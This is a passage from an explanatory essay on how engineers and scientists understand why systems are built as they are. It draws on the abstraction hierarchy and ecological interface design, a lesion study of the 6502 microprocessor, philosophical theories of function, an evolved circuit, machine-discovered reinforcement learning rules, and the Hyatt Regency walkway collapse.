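At the level of physical form there is a crack. At the level of physical function, a vessel no longer holds its contents, and so the plant is failing at one of its generalised functions, storing warm water. At the level of abstract function the water balance no longer closes. Vicente and Rasmussen write it as

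d*V*/d*t* = (*W*ᵢₙ − *W*ₒᵤₜ)/*ρ*,

where *V* is the volume in the reservoir, *W*ᵢₙ and *W*ₒᵤₜ are the masses of water entering and leaving per unit of time, and *ρ* is the density of water. Here 12 litres leave each minute while 10 arrive, so the reservoir will be empty in 50 minutes. The plant will then miss its purpose, since users will get less than they asked for.

Until then the temperature stays at 40 °C, because the escaping water takes its share of the stored energy with it. The temperature starts to fall when the operator reacts to the falling level by raising the inflow to 12 litres a minute. The volume then holds steady, but a heater that could warm 10 litres a minute by 30 degrees can warm 12 litres by only 25, so the reservoir cools towards 35 °C. An operator who thinks only about valves and levels may conclude that the heater has failed too.

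The effects of a fault spread upwards through the levels, but an operator can start searching for it at the top. In one of Vicente and Rasmussen's scenarios, the operator notices an unexpected temperature and first checks whether the amount of water has changed. If it hasn't, the problem must be in the energy balance, so the operator next checks whether the change is in the energy coming in or the energy going out. If it is in the energy coming in, the source is either the feedwater or the heater. Each check rules out a large part of the plant, so the operator need not inspect every component.

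Rasmussen held that people explain proper functioning from the top down and failure from the bottom up. For example, the heater is on because the water has to reach 40 °C, and the water has to reach 40 °C because the plant's purpose requires it. But no purpose explains a crack in the metal, so people start with the metal itself and work up to the consequences.

*Up and down the abstraction hierarchy*, by Lorin, describes the same switch in software. Lorin works on a system that releases new versions of programs in stages. When a colleague asks how to add a trial run before a release, Lorin answers in terms of functions, explaining that if a certain constraint is in the configuration, the system will launch the trial and wait for it to pass. When an alarm goes off, Lorin first asks whether somebody has just changed the code. This is one engineer's account of one job, but it matches what Rasmussen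 described in other trades.

The claim fits broken parts better than mistaken designs. If the library program charges higher fines than the library intended, every instruction in it still works, so a search from the bottom up will find no defect. The fault is a mismatch between the purpose and the means somebody chose for it, and only a person who knows both can see it.

### Putting the middle levels on the screen

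Control rooms have traditionally given each sensor its own dial. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to tying a shoelace by typing commands to two robot arms while watching 15 meters that show the positions of the arms, the laces and the shoe. All the data might be there, but a snapped lace would be hard to notice.

A conventional diagram of DURESS shows the targets, the equipment and its layout but leaves out the two middle levels, so the operator has to work out the flows and balances mentally. Vicente and Rasmussen's alternative shows them. A funnel-shaped figure represents the water in each reservoir. Its top edge represents the inflow, its bottom edge the outflow and its height the amount stored. The side of the funnel is upright when the two flows match. When more water leaves than enters, the side slopes, and the further it leans, the faster the level should be falling. A second funnel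 represents energy, and a diagonal line between the two converts the stored energy into a temperature. The line tilts as the volume changes, so the operator can see that adding water will alter the temperature.

With the leak described above, the side of the water funnel would stand upright because the measured inflow equals the measured demand, but the level would still drop. The operator can infer from this contradiction that water is leaving by an unmetered route.

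Vicente and Rasmussen call the approach ecological interface design, after the ecological psychology of James Gibson, who held that animals directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. Operators should be able to see a balance as easily as they see that a chair is low enough to sit on. The same display should support knowledge-based reasoning, in which no practised skill or stored rule fits and people work out what to do from a model of how the system works.

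This should help with unforeseen faults because mass and energy are conserved whatever has broken, while a procedure covers only the failures its writer thought of. But operators can see only what the designer chose to draw, and Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that a fault could make some other quantity important. In their shoelace example, the tension of the lace would reveal the break, but none of the 15 meters measures it.

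### Six months with DURESS

Vicente, Klaus Christoffersen and colleagues tested the idea on DURESS II, a later version of the simulation. Six people operated it regularly for six months, three with an ecological display and three with a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. They started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and unusual faults. According to *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, the ecological display overall helped people detect faults faster, diagnose them more accurately and compensate for them faster. At the end the groups exchanged displays.

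Six months is a long time for a laboratory study, which makes it less likely that the advantage came from novelty. But only three people used each display, and the researchers found large differences between individuals. One display also had more information and presented it as shapes, so the experiment cannot separate the value of knowing the balances from the value of seeing them drawn. Vicente and Rasmussen had argued that analysis should settle what a display contains and that experiments should settle only its form, but an operator's employer might reasonably want evidence on both.

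In normal operation, participants with the ecological display were about as fast on average as those with the conventional diagram, but more consistent. The ecological display was associated with well-organised knowledge of the plant only among participants who thought about what they were seeing. A participant could also learn to move a line to a mark on the screen without asking what the line stood for, and end up with shallow knowledge and poor performance. The researchers did not assign participants a way of learning, just as Shen and Tamkin did not assign styles of AI use in their trial, so the results do not establish that the way of learning caused these differences.

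Results from other fields are also mixed. *Evaluation of an Ecological Interface Design for Military Command and Control* reports a test with experienced army officers in which an ecological interface had significant advantages over a version of an existing system on six of seven measures. *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* describes students who learned to keep aircraft apart either with an ecological display or by instruction. Once the display was removed, the groups performed about equally well, but those who had trained with it reasoned more laboriously and thought more about goals. The researchers take this as an early sign of deeper knowledge.

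*Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* summarises a simulation of air traffic control by Borst, Bijsterbosch, van Paassen and Mulder (2017), in which people supervised a system that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Displaying means-ends links gave them more insight into the situation, but also led them to take control from the automation whether or not its advice was faulty. Someone who can see several acceptable ways to reach a goal has less reason to accept the one a machine proposes. An operator who overrides good advice as well as bad is only partly doing the job of catching bad advice, although overriding good advice does little harm when the operator's own solution is just as safe.

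### Which level does it belong on?

Deciding what goes on each level of the hierarchy has proved difficult. Morten Lind, an engineer who had worked with Rasmussen, argued in *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003) that the levels and the relations between them were only vaguely defined. He wanted sharper distinctions and no fixed number of levels, though he recognised that the resulting method would apply to fewer kinds of work.

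Amelink discusses Lind's objections in detail. One is that the method does not tell analysts where to find the relevant knowledge, which level each piece belongs on, or how to check the result, so they copy published examples along with any hidden assumptions. Another is that the hierarchy puts two kinds of function under one heading. A coin functions as money because people agree to treat it as money, while a pump can move water because of how it is built. Philosophers have disputed at length how the two kinds are related.

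Defenders argue partly that critics have mistaken the examples for the theory. Amelink points out that Rasmussen did not prescribe the number of levels or their exact names, or limit abstract function to mass and energy. He left the scheme open so that analysts could fit it to their own field. But Amelink concedes that this openness causes the practical difficulties, and that it is still unclear exactly what the hierarchy represents. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), by researchers who use the approach themselves, likewise acknowledges that their work and that of others has raised concerns about usability and led to misconceptions.

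Lorin's example shows how much room the levels leave for interpretation. In DURESS, the level of abstract function contains conservation laws, which no designer can change. For the software system, Lorin puts three parts of the program on that level, including a loop that regularly checks whether a new version may move to the next stage. A programmer could have designed these parts differently. An operator can rely on conservation laws in any emergency, but a part of the program may itself have failed. The vagueness is therefore most harmful in systems such as software, where no physical law determines what the middle levels must contain.

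It is also not obvious where control systems belong in the five levels. A thermostat in DURESS would be a piece of equipment whose purpose would be to regulate other equipment. Lind proposed two linked hierarchies, one for the process and one for its control. Amelink reached a similar solution after analysing an aircraft control system that manages speed and height together through the aircraft's energy. A single hierarchy could show the reasons for the system's features, but it became so crowded that he had to leave out some design principles. He then gave each control problem its own hierarchy and nested them, so that keeping a small drone in stable flight, for example, lies below navigating it, which lies below completing its mission.

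Lind's alternative, multilevel flow modelling, describes a plant by the functions of its mass and energy flows. The Technical University of Denmark (DTU) gives the example of an oil platform, where a pump converts energy to circulate water, and the circulation serves the production of oil and gas. This stricter vocabulary suits plants with flows but would be less useful for describing a library.

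### Writing the reasons down

Rasmussen was mainly concerned with people who run a system, and Nancy Leveson, an American specialist in software safety, adapted the hierarchy for people who design and change one. Her intent specifications are documents that describe a system at successive levels: its purpose, the principles behind its design, its required external behaviour, its internal design, and its code or physical parts. Each level gives the reasons for the one below. Links between the levels let a reader trace a line of code back to the need it serves, or find the parts that a changed requirement affects. Her main example was TCAS II, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them whether to climb or descend.

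In an intent specification for DURESS, the entry for the cross-connected pipes would link up to the principle that either stream must be able to supply both reservoirs, and that principle would link to the requirement that the supply continue if a pump is blocked. An engineer who wanted to remove the pipes would see this requirement before doing so. The operator's version of the hierarchy has no obvious place to record why the pipes are there, because nobody needs to know that during normal running.

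Amelink concluded from his analyses that the hierarchy organizes knowledge about a system but does not supply it. If the designers never wrote down why they cross-connected the streams, an analyst can only guess. Even a complete set of links may leave out the designs that the engineers rejected. A link from the pipes to a reliable supply shows that the pipes are there to keep the supply reliable, but not why the engineers preferred them to a spare pump on each stream.

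## A microprocessor and two machine-made designs: how structure relates to purpose

When the designers' notes are missing, an analyst can still study the machine itself. Researchers can examine the whole circuit of one old microprocessor, the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections among each chip's 3,510 switching transistors. Their record is so accurate that a simulation based on it can run the original Atari games.

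Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the simulation to test neuroscience methods. Many neuroscientists hope that statistical analysis will reveal how a brain processes information once they have enough data on its wiring and activity. Nobody knows the right answer for a brain, so they cannot check such an analysis there, but they can check it on the chip because engineers know how it works. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the usual methods would recover this description starting from the transistors.

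### Breaking one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists learn what a brain region does partly by seeing what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording applied the same method to every transistor, one at a time. They forced the transistor's input high so that it stayed on, then started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall in separate runs. A game passed if the system drew the first picture. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play the games.

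| Effect of one stuck transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

If disabling a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, a researcher who knew nothing about computers might call it a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call such a finding grossly misleading, because the transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, that aren't specific to any game.

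An invented example shows how a part with a general job can seem to serve one game. The chip adds numbers in binary, and when a column overflows it carries a 1 to the next column. Suppose that one transistor, when stuck, suppresses the carry out of the fourth column, and that this carry is worth 16. The chip still adds 5 + 2 correctly, but it now gets 1 for 9 + 8. If only Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first picture, only Donkey Kong fails. The transistor's job is to help with carrying, and it would do the same job when the chip runs an accounting program.

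The test doesn't even show that a game needs the transistor. A transistor that is stuck on can short out a wire that other parts depend on, so a game might fail with the transistor stuck but run normally with it removed. The test also misses anything a game does only after its first picture, such as keeping score. It shows only that the game would not have started if this transistor had been stuck. Some philosophers base their account of explanation on "what if" facts like this, but such a fact doesn't show what the transistor contributes when it works.

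### What the recordings showed

Other methods produced results that resembled those of brain research just as closely. Some transistors switched more often when the most recently drawn point on the screen had a certain brightness, much as some brain cells respond to certain sights. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they displayed had no direct part in setting the brightness. Another analysis looked for regions of the chip whose activity helps to predict later activity elsewhere. It correctly found that the registers, which hold the numbers the chip is working on, influence the accumulator, where results collect. But when the chip ran Pitfall, the analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

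Another method reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These features are real, and someone who already knew how processors work could use them, but no one else could work out from them what the chip does with the data it reads.

Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, called the experiments rigged because the researchers already knew everything about the chip, but they needed that knowledge to check the results. A more serious problem is that the experiments may not have tested the methods fairly. A game uses many parts of the chip at once, and Jonas and Kording describe their own use of the methods as naive. If the chip had repeated the same addition over and over, breaking transistors would have identified the adder more clearly. Jonas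 and Kording answer that neuroscientists can't easily make a brain do one thing at a time either. That supports the comparison with brain research but doesn't settle what a skilled engineer could learn from the same simulation. They accept that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for them.

A brain may also differ too much from a processor for the comparison to work. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that a chip can be described as a hierarchy of parts, but nobody knows whether a brain can. Jonas and Kording list many other differences, though they think many of these should make the chip easier to analyze. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the goal as exposing weaknesses in the "understanding" that current techniques extract from large datasets. For people who study engineered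 systems, the difference between brains and chips matters less, because the 6502 certainly has a hierarchy of parts and the methods did not reveal it even with complete data.

### Physical object, human purpose

Better methods might have found the adders, but it is less clear that any study of the wiring could establish what the chip is for. In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, which outlines a research programme at Delft University of Technology, Kroes and Meijers (2002) argue that establishing an object's purpose takes a different kind of description. A technical artefact is a made object with both a physical structure and a purpose people give it. Physics describes the structure in terms of matter and causes, without using the concept of function.

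One sign of the difference is that an artefact can perform its function badly. A worn-out switch obeys the laws of physics just as well as a new one, so the standard for calling it bad must come from what people want it to do. A description of purposes is also incomplete, because a purpose such as adding numbers can only be achieved by some physical structure.

The 6502's decoder turns each instruction's code into signals for the rest of the chip. There are 256 possible codes, and the chip's manual defines 151 of them. The decoder doesn't reject the others, which set off whatever actions the wiring happens to produce. Some load the same number into two registers at once, which no official instruction does, and programmers have used them to save time. An analyst with a complete wiring diagram can predict what the chip will do with every code, but can't tell from the diagram which 151 were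 intended. For that, the analyst needs the manual, the programs people wrote for the chip or the memories of someone who worked on it.

Structure is still evidence of purpose. An engineer who had studied other processors would see that the official codes mostly do orderly, useful things, and could probably guess much of the manual. But the guess would also rely on knowledge of what designers usually want, which is not in the diagram.

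### Three theories of function

Philosophers disagree about what gives a part its function. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, breaks down what a whole system can do into the simpler abilities of its parts. His definition, which *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* sets out, gives a part a function only relative to an account of some ability of the system. The decoder functions as a translator of codes because it can translate them and a good account of how the chip runs programs mentions this ability.

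Engineers explain how a chip works in much the same way, but the definition seems to allow too many functions. The decoder gives off heat, so it functions as a heater relative to an account of how the chip warms its case. Cummins requires the account to be appropriate as well as adequate, which may exclude trivial cases like this one. Breakdowns are harder to deal with because the definition requires a part to be capable of its job. A dead decoder therefore has no function to fail at, although any engineer would call it faulty.

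*Functional Analysis and Etiology* stresses that Cummins mainly wanted to explain what a system can do, not why a part is there. The philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory addresses the second question. Millikan (2021) contrasts Cummins's functions with "proper functions", which she defined in a 1984 book. Roughly, a thing's proper function is whatever its predecessors did that explains why there are more of them. A heart both pumps and makes a noise, but animals have hearts today because earlier hearts pumped.

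Eaton, in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, extends this idea to artefacts and denies that their makers' intentions settle what they are for. On this view, the decoder's function is to run the official instructions, because factories kept copying the chip for that reason and not for its heat. A dead decoder has the same history as a working one, so it has the same function but fails to perform it. The unofficial codes played no part in that history at first, but translating them would become a function if a manufacturer later kept the old wiring because popular games relied on them. The first chip is a problem for this view because it had no predecessors. Defenders can reply that its function comes from its makers' plans, but this brings back the intentions Eaton wanted to do without.

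Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who helped to draw up the Delft programme, make plans central. A use plan is a series of actions by which someone can reach a goal with an artefact, such as writing a program with the codes in the manual and loading it into the machine. On their theory, a person can ascribe a function to an artefact if three conditions hold:

- The person believes that the artefact has a certain ability, and that this ability helps the plan to succeed.
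- The person can justify both beliefs.
- The people who developed the plan chose the artefact for that ability and passed the plan on to others.

The decoder's function is to translate the official codes, because the designers chose it for that purpose and passed the plan on through the manual. A programmer who finds a useful unofficial code and publishes it has developed a new plan, and relative to that plan the decoder has another function. The theory fits whole artefacts more easily than inner parts. No programmer handles a decoder directly, so the relevant plan for it is the one the chip's designers followed when they put the parts together.

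None of these theories implies that a transistor's function is to run Donkey Kong. In an account of how the chip runs the game, the transistor helps with a carry. No one chose or copied the transistor for the sake of the game, since the chip was on sale years before Donkey Kong came out in 1981.

Of the four kinds of understanding, Cummins's functions belong to understanding how a system works. Histories and plans partly explain why a part is there. But someone could know all of this about the decoder and still not know why the designers left 105 codes undefined when they could have made the chip reject them.

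### Doubts about the dual nature

Mitcham (2002), in *Do Artifacts Have Dual Natures?*, praised the Delft programme but remarked that it is hard even to say precisely what the dual nature of artefacts is. Kroes and Meijers also saw the difficulty. They have to explain either how a function that belongs to the object depends on what makers and users think, or how a function that belongs to people's thoughts attaches to a particular piece of silicon. Eaton avoids the second problem by relying on history. Other philosophers think that a whole community, more than individual designers, settles what a thing is for. *Produced to Use* observes that philosophers have concentrated on functions, although it is just as intuitive to think of artefacts as things that do not occur naturally.

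One can also accept that engineers need two vocabularies but deny that the object has two natures. A doctor and a tax inspector describe the same person in different terms, and nobody concludes that the person has a medical nature and a fiscal one. The conclusion about the decoder still holds, because whatever makes certain codes the intended ones, whether history, plans or the habits of a community, is not in the wiring.

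The 6502's designers at least had reasons for its mechanism, even if the chip contains no record of them. In the next two cases, people set a goal and a machine found the mechanism.

### A circuit that nobody drew

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes an experiment at the University of Sussex with a chip made of cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use a 10 by 10 square of cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure, and had no clock or outside components to help it measure time. Many people thought the task impossible because each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while the tones repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second.

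A program began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and calculated a score. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

|*k*₁*A* − *k*₂*B*|,

where *A* is the output voltage added up over the 1 kHz bursts, *B* is the same for the 10 kHz bursts, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are two nearly equal constants. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by mixing and slightly altering existing strings, with a preference for those that scored well. The best of the first 50 circuits gave out 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, after two weeks or more, the best circuit did the task without visible error.

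Thompson included the two constants to cancel a small measuring effect that would otherwise have raised the scores of circuits that merely copied the input. An earlier scoring method, which checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed because it gave no credit for tiny improvements. He left out the clock so that the search could exploit physical effects that engineers normally exclude. Human designers have to break a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise nobody could work out on paper what the system would do. This is partly why the 6502 has the hierarchy that Jonas and Kording hoped to recover.

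Thompson had no such reasons for the mechanism, so he had to investigate it as an outsider would. He fixed the cells' outputs at constant values, one after another, and left each fixed if this did no harm. In the end, 32 cells remained that he could not fix without making the circuit work less well, even though some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output. He thought these cells might act on their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. When he loaded the best circuit onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

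Researchers who later probed the circuit explained much of this. The unconnected cells lie beside or on the path of signals whose delays have to be just right, and they affect those delays. The researchers also worked out how most of the circuit turns a brief oscillation into a steady output.

The researchers could not find how the circuit measures time. When the input goes high, the whole circuit becomes still within about 20 billionths of a second. The input stays high for half a millisecond with the lower tone and a tenth as long with the higher one. Within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, the output correctly indicates whether the pulse was long or short, although the researchers could detect no activity while the input was high and the circuit was still. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips worked. The researchers guessed that a stray electrical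 charge builds up or drains away during the pulse, but could not confirm it.

Davidson's magazine article *Creatures from primordial silicone* describes a version of the circuit that distinguished the words "go" and "stop". Davidson points out that Thompson could not ask the designer how it worked, because there wasn't one. We can still answer some questions about why the circuit is the way it is. The unconnected cells adjust delays, which keeps the output steady, and a steady output scored better. The analysis therefore explains more than the fact that the circuit scored well, because it shows how these cells improved its score.

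On Millikan's theory, the unconnected cells plausibly have the proper function of adjusting the delays, just as an organ shaped by natural selection has a proper function. On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, the circuit as a whole has a function because Thompson chose it for its ability to tell the tones apart, but the unconnected cells have none because nobody chose them for what they do.

Other features have no such explanation. The finished circuit gives 5 volts for the higher tone, while its ancestors in generation 1,400 mostly gave 5 volts for the lower one. The formula takes an absolute value, so both arrangements score the same and there was no reason to prefer either.

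Although the researchers did not know what in the circuit measures the time, their incomplete explanation was enough to answer one practical question. The engineers worried that such a strange circuit might run well for a long time and then suddenly misbehave. But every time the input goes high, it resets the circuit to the same stable state, which makes a slow build-up of trouble very unlikely.

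### A learning rule that nobody wrote

A program contains no stray charges, so one might expect a machine-made program to be easier to explain. The example here is a rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a video game. People have usually designed the rules by which agents learn. A classic one concerns *V*(*s*), the agent's estimate of the future reward it can expect from a situation *s*:

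*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

After a move, the agent receives a reward *r* and enters a new situation *s*′. The expression in brackets is the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before. The number *α* sets how far the agent corrects its estimate, and *γ*, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A reader can find the reason for every symbol in a textbook.

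In 2020, Oh, Hessel and colleagues, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, still called it an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to ideas as basic as this estimate. Five years later, a team at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that it had found a rule by machine that beat many existing ones. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) had their agents make extra predictions to which the researchers assigned no meaning. A neural network called the meta-network then used an agent's predictions and rewards to determine how the agent should change. At first the meta-network's settings were random, so the agents followed an arbitrary rule. In simplified form, the search alternates between two steps:

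*θ* ← *θ* − *a*∇*L*(*θ*, *η*)

*η* ← *η* + *b*∇*J*(*θ*).

Here *θ* stands for the agent's settings and *η* for the meta-network's. In the first step, the agent learns by reducing *L*, a penalty that the meta-network defines. In the second, the search adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have increased *J*, the agents' success after learning. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to *θ* in the first step and *η* in the second, and *a* and *b* set the step sizes. Many agents in different environments share one meta-network, which favours a rule that works across many environments.

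The team first ran the search on 57 Atari games and then added more varied environments. In a *Nature* commentary, Lehman (2025) notes that the resulting algorithm did better than human-designed ones on several unfamiliar tasks.

Like Thompson, the team could explain the search. They used a neural network because it is more flexible than a formula, and they left the extra predictions undefined so that the search could find kinds of prediction nobody had thought of. When they analysed the result, they found that the predictions pick out things a moderate time ahead, including large rewards and how undecided the agent will be about its next actions.

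The team also published the meta-network's settings, so anyone can inspect every number in the rule, as Jonas and Kording could inspect every transistor. In the chip study, some transistors tracked the brightness of the screen without directly affecting it. Likewise, a prediction that rises before a large reward may not be what the rule uses to learn about rewards. Researchers who look inside large AI models face the same difficulty on a much bigger scale.

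The finding is still a fuller answer than "it scored well". An agent that can tell when a large reward is coming could plausibly learn more from the moves that lead to it, and the search would then have favoured rules that encourage such predictions. This would explain why the predictions are useful, but not why the rule combines them one way rather than another that would have worked as well. There may be no reason for that beyond the random starting point.

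In one case, people turned a machine-found rule into one they could explain. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* describes a search for a single component, called a drift function, within a family of learning rules that all have theoretical guarantees. The researchers analysed the drift function they found and used what they learned to write an ordinary formula. Since people had designed everything else in the rule, there was much less to explain than in a rule that is entirely a neural network. It is harder to say whether researchers usually give up performance for a rule they can read, because Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, found a severe lack of comparisons between the different ways of searching.

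People can also change a machine-made design without explaining it, by running the search again. After Thompson moved his circuit to another part of the chip, 100 more generations restored perfect performance. To make later circuits more robust, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures. Tolerance of heat and cold would then be a requirement that someone had chosen and could explain, even if nobody knew how the circuit met it. But a repeated search ensures only what the test measures. The temperature of the first chip had varied by about 10 °C during the experiment, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. But when Thompson cooled the chip further by opening the laboratory windows, stray pulses appeared in the output.

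## The Hyatt Regency walkways and knowing why a design is as it is

Unlike Thompson's circuit, the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City had a designer whom the builders could telephone. Three walkways hung from the roof on steel rods across the hotel's lobby. On 17 July 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, the second- and fourth-floor walkways fell during a dance contest, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. *Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways*, a chapter in an engineering casebook, describes it as the deadliest structural collapse in US history apart from terrorist attacks. The builders had changed the way the rods held the walkways, and the engineer in charge had approved the change.

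### One rod or two

The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one. Each walkway was supported by three steel box beams, which were hollow crosspieces made by welding two channels together. A rod passed through each end of each beam. The engineers' drawings showed six unbroken rods, each running from the roof through a fourth-floor beam and down to a second-floor beam, with a nut and washer under each beam to hold it up.

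Havens Steel Company, which made the steelwork, replaced each rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam. The other started from the same beam, ten centimetres further in, and ran down to the second floor. According to Texas A&M University's teaching case *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2017), Havens wanted to avoid threading the whole rod. A continuous rod would have needed several metres of screw thread for the upper walkway's nut to reach its place.

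Let *P* be the load that one walkway puts on each rod. With a continuous rod, the nut under the fourth-floor beam holds up only that beam's share of its own walkway, which is *P*. The second-floor load, also *P*, passes straight up the rod. With two rods, the lower one hangs from the fourth-floor beam and pulls it down with a force *P*. The beam still has its own walkway to carry, so the nut beneath it must hold

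*P* + *P* = 2*P*.

The upper rod and the roof carry 2*P* in both designs. Two people hanging from a rope put the same load on it whether both grip the rope or the lower one holds the upper one's ankles, but in the second case the upper person's hands must support the weight of both.

The US National Bureau of Standards, in its *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), put *P* at about 90 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of nine tonnes. This is the walkway's own weight plus the weight of the crowd that the city's building code required designers to allow for. Under the steel rules behind the code, a connection should also have a safety margin, so that it does not fail below about 1.67 times its design load. The Bureau estimated the actual strengths by loading copies of the beams until they failed, and checked the results on pieces of the wreckage.

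| Each fourth-floor connection | One rod, as drawn | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load | 90 kN | 181 kN |
| Strength expected under the code | 151 kN | 302 kN |
| Average strength, estimated from tests | 91 kN | 83 kN |
| Share of the expected strength | 60% | 27% |

The original connection therefore also fell well short of the code. It would have survived that evening, because no connection would have carried more than about 51 kN. In the walkways as built, the most heavily loaded connection carried up to 95 kN, of which 84 kN came from the walkways and only 11 kN from people. The Bureau's best estimate of that connection's strength was 81 kN, less than the load from the empty walkways. Since the walkways had stood for a year, the connection's true strength was presumably nearer the top of the Bureau's range of 73 to 90 kN.

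The Bureau counted at most about 63 people on the two walkways and calculated that their dancing made no significant difference. Once one connection gave way, the others could not take over its load. The third-floor walkway, which hung from its own rods, stayed up, although its connections had the same weak design.

### What if things had been different?

The Bureau's findings explain the collapse in a sense that the philosopher James Woodward develops in *Explanation, Invariance, Intervention* (1997). On his account, an explanation shows how the outcome would have changed if the conditions had been different, not just that the outcome was to be expected. It therefore lets people answer a range of "what if things had been different" questions. The answers describe counterfactual dependence, the relation in which one thing would have been different had another been different.

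Woodward (2000) connects this with control: an explanatory relationship is one that people could in principle use to change one thing by changing another. It need not be a law of nature. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser according to

*Y* = *a*₁*X*₁ + *a*₂*X*₂ + *U*,

where *Y* is the height, *X*₁ the water, *X*₂ the fertiliser and *U* everything unknown. The formula explains the height if it correctly predicts roughly how much the plant would have gained from more water. Breaking single transistors in the 6502 also answered what-if questions, but each answer concerned one part and one way of breaking it, with no pattern connecting them. For the walkways there is a pattern, because a connection fails when its load exceeds its strength, and both depend on things that an engineer can change.

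People on the project could have asked at least three such questions before the hotel opened.

Anyone trained to draw the forces on a beam could have worked out what would happen to the load on the fourth-floor connection if each rod became two. That included Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural engineering firm G.C.E., and engineers at Havens. But each company thought the other was responsible for designing the connection, as the Missouri Court of Appeals recounts in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design it, while Havens took his drawing to show a finished design. When a technician at G.C.E. noticed the second set of rods and asked about it, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept." The change left the loads on the roof and the upper rods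 the same, but it changed the load on the connection.

*Would the walkways stay up with a crowd on them?* Nobody on the project could have answered this without further work, because it requires the connection's strength as well as its load. The standard steel manual did not include a connection of this type. The National Bureau of Standards thought that without tests or a proven model nobody could be reasonably certain of its strength. Duncan said that he had made one of the necessary calculations, but G.C.E.'s records did not contain it, and the court inferred that he had not done the work needed to establish that two rods were safe. He nevertheless assured an architect that they were. (Duncan's side maintained that the architect had asked only about appearance.)

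*Would two rods be safe with a stronger connection?* An engineer at either company who could design special connections could have worked this out. The box beams had no plates or stiffeners to spread the concentrated force from the nut. *Hyatt-Regency Walkway Collapse*, a paper published two years after the accident, reports analyses and tests of replicas strengthened with a heavy washer plate or an end plate. An engineer who had noticed the doubled load could have let Havens keep its easier assembly and asked for a stronger beam.

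Another chance to ask came in October 1979, when part of the lobby roof fell during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. to check the design of the entire lobby, and the firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, though it had checked only the roof steel. The state licensing board later revoked the licences of Duncan and his supervisor, Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the drawings, and the court upheld the decision.

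### A cause and a reason

A "why" question here can be about a cause or a design reason. The Bureau found what caused the walkways to fall, but it could not learn from measurements on steel why the drawings showed continuous rods. It tried to obtain the original design calculations and failed.

Duncan may have chosen continuous rods to keep the lower walkway's weight off the upper beam, or he may have drawn one rod through both beams simply because it was the obvious design. His answer to the technician fits the second possibility better, since an engineer trying to protect the upper beam would probably have seen that splitting the rods would hang the lower walkway from it. But he may also have forgotten his reason or not looked closely at the new drawing. Havens's reason for changing the rods is better documented than Duncan's reason for the original design.

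A design reason is a kind of cause, because it leads someone to draw one thing and not another, so Woodward's questions apply to it too. One could ask whether the drawing would have been different if nobody had cared about the load on the upper beam. The answer depends on facts about a decision, whereas the answers about the collapse depend on facts about steel, and a person could know either set of facts without the other.

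To change the design safely, Havens mainly needed to know what the continuous rods did. They kept the lower walkway's weight off the upper beam, whether or not anyone had intended this and whether or not a theory of function would count it as their function. A written reason would still have helped by drawing attention to that effect. If the drawing had included a note that the upper beam must not support the lower walkway, the fabricator, the technician and the architect could all have seen the conflict without calculating anything. Duncan's preliminary sketches contained information about the loads, but the final drawings left some of it out.

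### Whether being told is enough

Such a note would have prevented the mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether its readers would have understood the design or only known a fact about it.

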